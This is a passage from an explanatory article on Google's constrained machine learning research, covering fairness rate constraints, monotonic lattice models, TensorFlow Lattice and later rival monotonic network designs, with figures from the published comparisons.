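| Proxy-Lagrangian, mixture of 3 models | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Using the hinge for both players overshot the target and reduced accuracy. The proxy-Lagrangian did not measurably reduce accuracy and reached 95.0% for both groups in training, but it fell just short on new data.

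In their longer 2018 paper, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues ran tests on seven datasets, four of them from Google. In one test, they trained a classifier to discard irrelevant search results. The new classifier, a lattice model, had to keep at least 95% of the old one's correct decisions in each of ten regions and obey 9,740 monotonicity constraints. The old classifier had an error rate of 39.7%. Training without the regional requirements cut this to 27.6% but violated the requirement by 32 percentage points in the worst region. With the requirements, the proxy-Lagrangian mixture had 32.4% error and a violation of 1.3 points. Adding the regional requirements therefore gave up some of the improvement to protect the regions that would have lost most, and it worked alongside the monotonicity constraints.

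The seven tests did not show that the full theory was necessary. The proxy method usually solved the training problem better than the hinge, but on new data accuracy often traded off against meeting the constraints. The best single saved model was never clearly worse than the mixture, which is convenient because a random classifier like the mixture is harder to debug, and people may think it unfair if identical applicants get different answers.

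### The software and the choice of constraints

The library TensorFlow Constrained Optimization lets engineers write these limits as short formulas. It began as part of TensorFlow, and Google later moved it to its own repository. When Zaldivar announced it in 2020, the main example was a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia-style discussion pages. Only 1.3% of the comments mentioned sexuality, and many of those were toxic, so an unconstrained model learned to treat the topic as a sign of toxicity. When the developers limited false alarms on comments about sexuality, gender identity, religion and race, false alarms fell significantly on all four topics, with almost no loss of accuracy.

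Zaldivar also warned that a badly chosen limit can do harm. If one of four groups is much harder to classify than the others, the only way to achieve equal accuracy may be to make the model worse for the other three. Requiring at least 75% accuracy for every group avoids this, if 75% is achievable. The team's "not worse off" goal similarly requires a new model to be at least as accurate for each group as the one it replaces.

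### When constraints fail on new data

A model can overfit a constraint as well as its training examples. Cotter and colleagues saw this most clearly when matching business listings. They required 95% recall in each of 16 countries, among other targets, but had only 11,560 training examples. The proxy-Lagrangian mixture met every target in training but missed targets by up to 9 percentage points on test data. On their version of the census problem, the mixture missed its fairness target by as much as the unconstrained model did. The training data had only 345 Black people with high incomes, too few to estimate a rate reliably.

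Their simplest advice is to set a stricter limit than the one required. Cotter, Gupta and others also developed a method in which the model player learns from one set of examples and the penalty player checks the constraints on another, so the model can't pass the check by memorising examples. They report that this improves results on new data in both theory and practice. Google Research's *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)* (2019) includes the method as an option.

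### Unreliable group labels

A fairness constraint also depends on knowing who belongs to which group. Suppose a bank approves 50% of one group and 30% of another, the groups are the same size, and a random fifth of each is recorded as belonging to the other group. The recorded approval rates are then 46% and 34%, so the gap appears to be 12 points when it is really 20. A model could therefore keep the recorded gap within a set limit while the true gap exceeds it.

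In their 2020 paper on this problem, Wang, Narasimhan, Gupta and others used robust optimisation, which requires the model to meet the constraint for every set of true groups that is plausible given the noisy labels. This protects against label errors of a known size, but someone has to estimate that size, and a cautiously high estimate makes the constraint harder to meet.

### Ranking and later work

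Narasimhan worked on extending the method beyond yes-or-no decisions. In ranking, engineers can count pairs of items instead of single decisions, and compare how often the system places the more relevant item first for each group that item might come from. With Cotter and Gupta, he also added a third player to the game to handle measures that are not simple sums of rates, such as the F-measure, which combines recall with precision (the share of positive decisions that are correct).

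Google Research last added code to the software in July 2021 and had added nothing more by the second half of 2025. The lack of updates doesn't show whether Google still uses rate constraints in its own products. Other developers offer similar tools. For example, Cooper, by Jose Gallego-Posada and Juan Ramirez, provides Lagrangian methods for PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow.

### Ethical rules for individual cases

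In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) proposed using monotonicity to enforce fairness rules such as "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". This is a deontological approach, which judges an action by whether it follows a rule. They classed statistical parity and similar goals as consequentialist, which means judging an action by its results. Like any shape constraint, a monotonicity rule is guaranteed to hold on new data. A rule about merit, such as never penalising better grades, also needs no group labels.

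In their law-school example, Wang and Gupta used records of 27,234 students to predict who would pass the bar exam from college grades and LSAT scores. Among students with an LSAT score of 15 on the dataset's scale, a neural network rated those with a 2.7 grade average more likely to pass than those with a 3.5. Boosted trees made similar errors. Wang and Gupta then trained an additive model, which sums one learned curve per input, and constrained both curves so that higher grades or LSAT scores could never lower the prediction. This removed the unfair penalties with no visible loss of accuracy. The constrained model's test accuracy was 94.97%, against 94.89% for both the neural network and the same additive model without constraints.

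The credit example used data on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. Without constraints, a model with two inputs predicted that people five or six months behind on their bills were less likely to default than people two or three months behind. Only 122 customers in the training data were three or more months behind, so the pattern was probably noise. Requiring that paying earlier never count against a customer barely changed test accuracy, which rose from 81.55% to 81.60%.

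With all 24 inputs and six constraints, however, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attributed this to chance, because training accuracy had barely moved, from 82.44% to 82.35%. That explanation is possible but not entirely convincing. The test set had about 6,000 customers, so the fall amounts to about 70 extra errors. Assuming both models were tested on the same customers, chance would readily produce a gap that large only if their predictions differed for more than 1,000 of them. Repeating the comparison on other random splits of the data would help show whether chance was the cause.

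For school funding, they used 619,327 projects from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers ask the public for money. The model predicted which projects the site would class as "exciting". The constraints prevented a project's score from falling because its school was poorer or it helped more students. With 28 inputs, the model ranked projects equally well with and without the constraints. The constraints reduced the largest gap in favour of richer schools, already small at 0.75 percentage points, to 0.26.

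Monotonicity does not guarantee statistical parity, because the groups may differ in their other inputs. Suppose a model funds 80% of poor schools and 70% of rich schools in one state, and 20% of poor schools and 10% of rich schools in another. It favours poor schools in both states. But if 90% of the rich schools are in the first state and 90% of the poor schools are in the second, it funds 64% of rich schools overall and 26% of poor ones. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the total.

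Wang and Gupta proved a limit on how bad the reversal can be. If a model with non-negative scores never favours a rich school over a poor one with the same other inputs, then

$$E[f \mid \text{rich}] \le C \cdot E[f \mid \text{poor}]$$

where $E$ is the average score and $C$ is the largest ratio, over all values of the other inputs, between how common that value is among rich schools and how common it is among poor ones. If 60% of rich schools and 50% of poor schools are in the generous state, and the rest are in the other, $C$ is 1.2, so the average for rich schools can be at most 20% higher. In the extreme example, $C$ is 9 and the bound is useless, since nine times 26% is more than 100%. Adding inputs tends to make the groups easier to tell apart and so raises $C$, which Wang and Gupta think is why the constraints narrowed the funding gap less with 28 inputs than with two.

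## How was the lattice idea extended, and what did later researchers do with it?

A single lattice could handle only about 20 inputs, so the team first added up many small lattices and then stacked them in layers.

### Ensembles of small lattices

*Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* (Canini, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) replaced the single large table with a weighted sum of small lattices, each of which takes only a few of the inputs. A hundred five-input lattices have 3,200 entries in total. If no small lattice's output falls as an input rises, and no weight is negative, the sum can't fall either. The method rules out some valid models, because a sum can be monotonic even when one of its parts is not.

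Inputs can interact only if they share a lattice, so the grouping matters. Random groups work if there are enough of them. The team's Crystals algorithm instead starts by training a two-input lattice on every pair of inputs and measuring how strongly the two interact. This measure, called torsion, is the squared difference between the slopes of two parallel edges. In the business-matching example, a better name match added 0.4 to the score whether or not the streets matched, so the torsion was zero. If the two middle entries were both 0.1, a better name match would add 0.1 when the streets differ and 0.9 when they match, and the torsion would be $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Crystals then swaps inputs between lattices to bring high-torsion pairs together. On a Google problem with 12 inputs, searching through random groupings could take 1,000 times as much computation to do as well as Crystals.

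In the largest test, models trained on 500,000 examples predicted whether a search result was a good match for a user. They used 54 inputs, nine of them monotonic. Crystals ensembles were only 0.25 to 0.30 percentage points more accurate than random forests, but the forests used about ten times as much memory and took about ten times as long to run.

Canini and colleagues also proved that an ensemble whose lattices share one set of calibrators is equivalent to a single lattice over all the inputs. For a problem with 14 inputs, they trained 300 lattices with 153,600 entries in total, then merged them into one table of 16,384 entries, which cut memory and running time by a factor of ten. Such an ensemble therefore can't represent anything that one big lattice couldn't, but it has the advantage that engineers can train it.

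### Deep lattice networks

*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes networks that alternate three kinds of layer: calibrators, ensembles of lattices, and linear layers that compute weighted sums of their inputs. The linear layers learn which inputs to combine, so engineers no longer need the pairwise tests in Crystals, which took up much of the training time when there were more than 50 inputs.

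As with a calibrator and its lattice, stacking layers preserves monotonicity because a chain of non-decreasing functions is itself non-decreasing. Suppose a higher income must never lower a loan applicant's score. If $g$ is the first layer, $f$ is the second, and $x'$ is the same applicant as $x$ with a higher income, then $g(x) \le g(x')$, so $f(g(x)) \le f(g(x'))$. The same step works for any number of layers, provided every path from income to the output is non-decreasing. The network ensures this by treating the output of any lattice with a monotonic input as a monotonic input to the next layer.

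A lattice can be monotonic in some inputs and leave others, such as the month of the application, unconstrained. An ordinary neural network can also guarantee monotonicity if none of its weights is negative. But according to The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, all the weights in its hidden layers must then be non-negative even if only a few inputs need to be monotonic, so the network loses much of its flexibility.

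One of the paper's tests was to classify users' intent from 49 inputs, 19 of them monotonic. Seungil You and colleagues trained on data from the United States and tested on data from 20 other countries. The deep lattice network got 72.48% of the test cases right, compared with 72.01% for Crystals. The gain over Crystals was smaller on the other three problems. On one of them, the deep network reduced the mean squared error from 1.2109 to 1.2096 but used 81,601 parameters, compared with 1,980 for Crystals.

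Monotonic neural networks predate the team's work. Archer and Wang trained networks with positive weights in 1993, and Sill built one from maxima and minima of linear functions in 1998. In 2010 Daniels and Velikova extended Sill's design to models in which only some inputs are monotonic, and proved that it can approximate any such function. Seungil You and colleagues used that theorem to show that their own networks can do the same. They added the lattice as a building block and worked at a larger scale. They found no earlier monotonic neural network demonstrated on more than 10 inputs or more than a few thousand examples, while their own tests went up to 90 inputs and 1.5 million examples.

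### Diminishing returns, trust and sets

The team also worked out how to impose rules other than monotonicity. In 2018 Gupta, Dara Bahri, Cotter and Canini published a method for diminishing returns. When a model recommends coffee shops, for example, each extra kilometre should hurt a shop's score less than the one before. If $\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3, \dots$ are the heights of the distance calibrator at evenly spaced distances, the rule is

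$$\theta_i - \theta_{i+1} \ \ge\ \theta_{i+1} - \theta_{i+2} \ \ge\ 0$$

If the second kilometre lowers a shop's score by 0.2, the third can lower it by at most 0.2. Like monotonicity, the rule is a set of simple inequalities between table entries.

A trust constraint governs a pair of inputs, such as a restaurant's average rating and its number of reviews. An average is more reliable when it comes from 500 reviews than from three, so a good average should raise the score more, and a bad one lower it more, when there are many reviews. In a lattice with two points per input, the range of scores for many reviews must enclose the range for few. For instance, as the rating rises, the score might go from 0.4 to 0.6 for a restaurant with few reviews and from 0.1 to 0.9 for one with many. Monotonicity can't express this rule, because extra reviews raise the score of a good restaurant and lower that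 of a bad one.

Set functions deal with inputs that vary in number, such as the reviews of a product. The general form, which Zaheer and co-authors proposed in 2017, is

$$\hat{y} = \rho\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi(x_m)\Big)$$

Here $x_m$ describes the $m$-th review, $\phi$ turns each review into a few numbers, and $\rho$ turns their sum into a score. Because the numbers are summed, the order of the reviews doesn't affect the score. The team built $\phi$ and $\rho$ from lattice layers so that more stars in any one review can never lower the product's score. A trust constraint can also give experienced reviewers more influence. Cotter and colleagues (2018) reported in *Interpretable Set Functions* that these models were about as accurate as unconstrained networks. A follow-up on shape constraints for set functions appeared in 2019.

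### TensorFlow Lattice

Google made these methods available to outsiders through TensorFlow Lattice, a free library it announced in 2017. The library includes ready-made models, both ways of grouping inputs into ensembles, and separate layers that users can combine with ordinary neural networks. Narayan and Zhao suggest a film-revenue model in which a standard network processes the names of the director and actors, while lattice layers ensure that a bigger budget never lowers the forecast. They advise caution with rules for pairs of inputs deep inside a network, where their combined effect is hard to work out.

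It is unclear whether Google still maintains the library. TensorFlow's overview page gives no release dates or maintenance status, and the newest paper it lists is from 2020.

### Criticisms and rival designs

The most common complaint about lattices is that they are complicated and require a lot of computation. Akhil Gupta, Shukla and colleagues made it in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019), where they also called lattices structurally rigid and objected that interpolation produces a "step-wise and non-intuitive" relationship between input and output. (Maya Gupta was not a co-author.) The complaint about computation is fair for large lattices, though ensembles exist to avoid them. The objection about steps seems wrong, since an interpolated surface has no jumps. Their own method penalises a network during training wherever its output slopes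 the wrong way, which works with any network but does not guarantee monotonicity.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) added the missing guarantee in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*. They train an ordinary network with a similar penalty, then use an optimisation program to find the lowest slope anywhere in the range of inputs. If that slope is zero or higher, the network is certified as monotonic. If not, they increase the penalty and train again. The search is feasible because their networks are made of flat pieces with constant slopes. The number of pieces grows quickly, so they check deep networks two layers at a time, which took less than four seconds with 100 neurons in the first layer.

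They also ran a direct comparison with deep lattice networks and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, with its monotonicity setting turned on.

| Problem | Deep lattice network | Certified network | Monotonic XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending (accuracy) | 67.9% | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| Predicting comments on blogs (error, lower is better) | 0.161 | 0.158 | 0.176 |
| Predicting loan defaults (accuracy) | 65.1% | 65.2% | 63.7% |
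| Detecting disease from chest X-rays and patient data (accuracy) | 65.4% | 66.3% | 64.4% |

The certified networks beat the deep lattice networks in all four tests, with 26% to 72% fewer parameters. The savings in size are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. In the reoffending test, the gain of 0.9 percentage points amounts to about 11 of 1,235 people. The X-ray comparison was uneven, because Liu and colleagues retrained the image-processing part of their own system but gave the lattice network fixed image features. When they fixed the features for their own network too, its accuracy was 62.3%, below the lattice network's 65.4%. Liu and colleagues also ran all these tests themselves, so they may have tuned their own method more carefully.

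In 2023 Runje and Shankaranarayana returned to the positive-weight networks of 1993. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), a paper on causal reasoning, explains why such networks can't learn diminishing returns with the usual building blocks. Those building blocks are curves that bend only upwards, and adding or stacking them with positive weights gives another curve that bends only upwards. Runje and Shankaranarayana's constrained monotonic networks include altered building blocks that remove this limit, so they can approximate any continuous monotonic function without look-up tables.

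Kim and Lee's scalable monotonic networks, presented in 2024, have separate routes for constrained and free inputs. Information can pass from the free route to the constrained one but not back, so the free inputs can affect the output in any way, while increasing a constrained input can only move the output in its set direction. In Kim and Lee's own tests, these networks beat both deep lattice networks and certified networks, and did about as well as, or slightly better than, constrained monotonic networks.

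### Forecasting sunlight with a lattice network

By 2025, then, deep lattice networks had lost several published comparisons, all of them run by the inventors of rival methods. Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks*, got the opposite result on a problem that suits lattices well. They forecast hourly sunlight at a weather station in Norway up to 36 hours ahead, to help solar-power producers bid in the energy market. A bidder needs to know the range of likely outcomes, so the model takes a probability $\tau$ as an extra input and predicts the level that sunlight will stay below with that probability. Training uses the pinball loss, where $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ the forecast:

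$$\ell_\tau(y,\hat{y}) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y}\\ (1-\tau)\,(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y}\end{cases}$$

When $\tau$ is 0.9, the loss penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the forecast up to the 90% quantile. An unconstrained network can still forecast a lower value for the 90% quantile than for the 50% quantile. Making the output monotonic in $\tau$ prevents this.

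Members of Gupta's team had applied deep lattice networks to this kind of problem in *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021). Narayan and colleagues later suggested using another network to condense the data first, but did not test the idea. Erdmann and colleagues tested it on data with 246 inputs for each hour. That was far too many for lattices, so they used a neural network designed for sequences to condense four days of data into 128 numbers. They trained this network and the lattice network together, which Liu and colleagues had said was impossible with deep lattice networks.

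| Final layers | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | 43.3 | 74.5 |
| Scalable monotonic network | 47.5 | 81.7 |
| Unconstrained neural network | 42.6 | 72.9 |

These figures are averages over five training runs. The lattice network beat the scalable monotonic network on both measures, though the two were about equal on a score for the whole range of forecasts. The lattice network did not differ significantly from the unconstrained network, whose forecasts contradicted each other about 3% of the time. The researchers who had adapted the lattice network ran this comparison themselves, using one station and one year. The old complaint about computing demands still applied, since the lattice network had more than twice as many parameters as the scalable monotonic network and took over two seconds per forecast pass on a laptop. Erdmann and colleagues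 wrote their code with pytorch-lattice, a 2024 package by Bakst, so lattice models no longer depend on Google's library.

### Comparisons and passing citations

Direct use like this seems less common than citation. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) cites the team's work as a precursor and uses Crystals as a baseline. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network has a learned one-dimensional curve on every connection, much like a calibrator. To keep each curve rising, Krasnov and colleagues compute each of its coefficients by adding a positive number to the one before. Training therefore can't make a curve fall, whereas a lattice model needs correcting after each training step. Their network scored 69.6% on the reoffending data, compared with 66.3% for Crystals. However, the Crystals figure matches the one Liu and colleagues published in 2020, so it appears to be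 reused, and the comparison omits the newer deep lattice networks.

Other papers mention lattices only as background. In *MERIT* (2025, first presented in 2023), Quan, Zheng and colleagues describe how the Chinese travel site Fliggy ranks hotels. They wanted hotel owners to see that better service would improve their ranking, which is close to the Glass Box team's own argument for monotonicity. But they cite deep lattice networks only to remark on their complexity, and built their system on the positive-weight design of 1993. In a two-week live test, the booking rate rose by 1.5%.

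Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, cites lattices in a survey of earlier work. Tan also points out that lenders can already guarantee monotonicity by feeding suitable summaries of a borrower's history into boosted trees with a monotonicity setting. A new monotonic model therefore has to beat those trees, not just an unconstrained model. In Liu and colleagues' results, deep lattice networks beat such trees on three of four problems.

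*The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (Kriuk, 2026) also cites the team briefly, and questions how researchers measure the accuracy lost to shape constraints. A model that ignores an input automatically obeys any monotonicity rule about it. The best constrained model therefore can't be worse than the best model without that input, and if other inputs carry the same information, even a false rule will reduce accuracy by almost nothing. When Kriuk predicted the severity of wildfires, rules about the weather lowered the model's score by 0.047 if location was also an input, and by 0.347 if it was not. The team's reports that monotonicity reduced accuracy little or not at all are likewise weak evidence that the rules were true, unless the constrained inputs mattered to the prediction.
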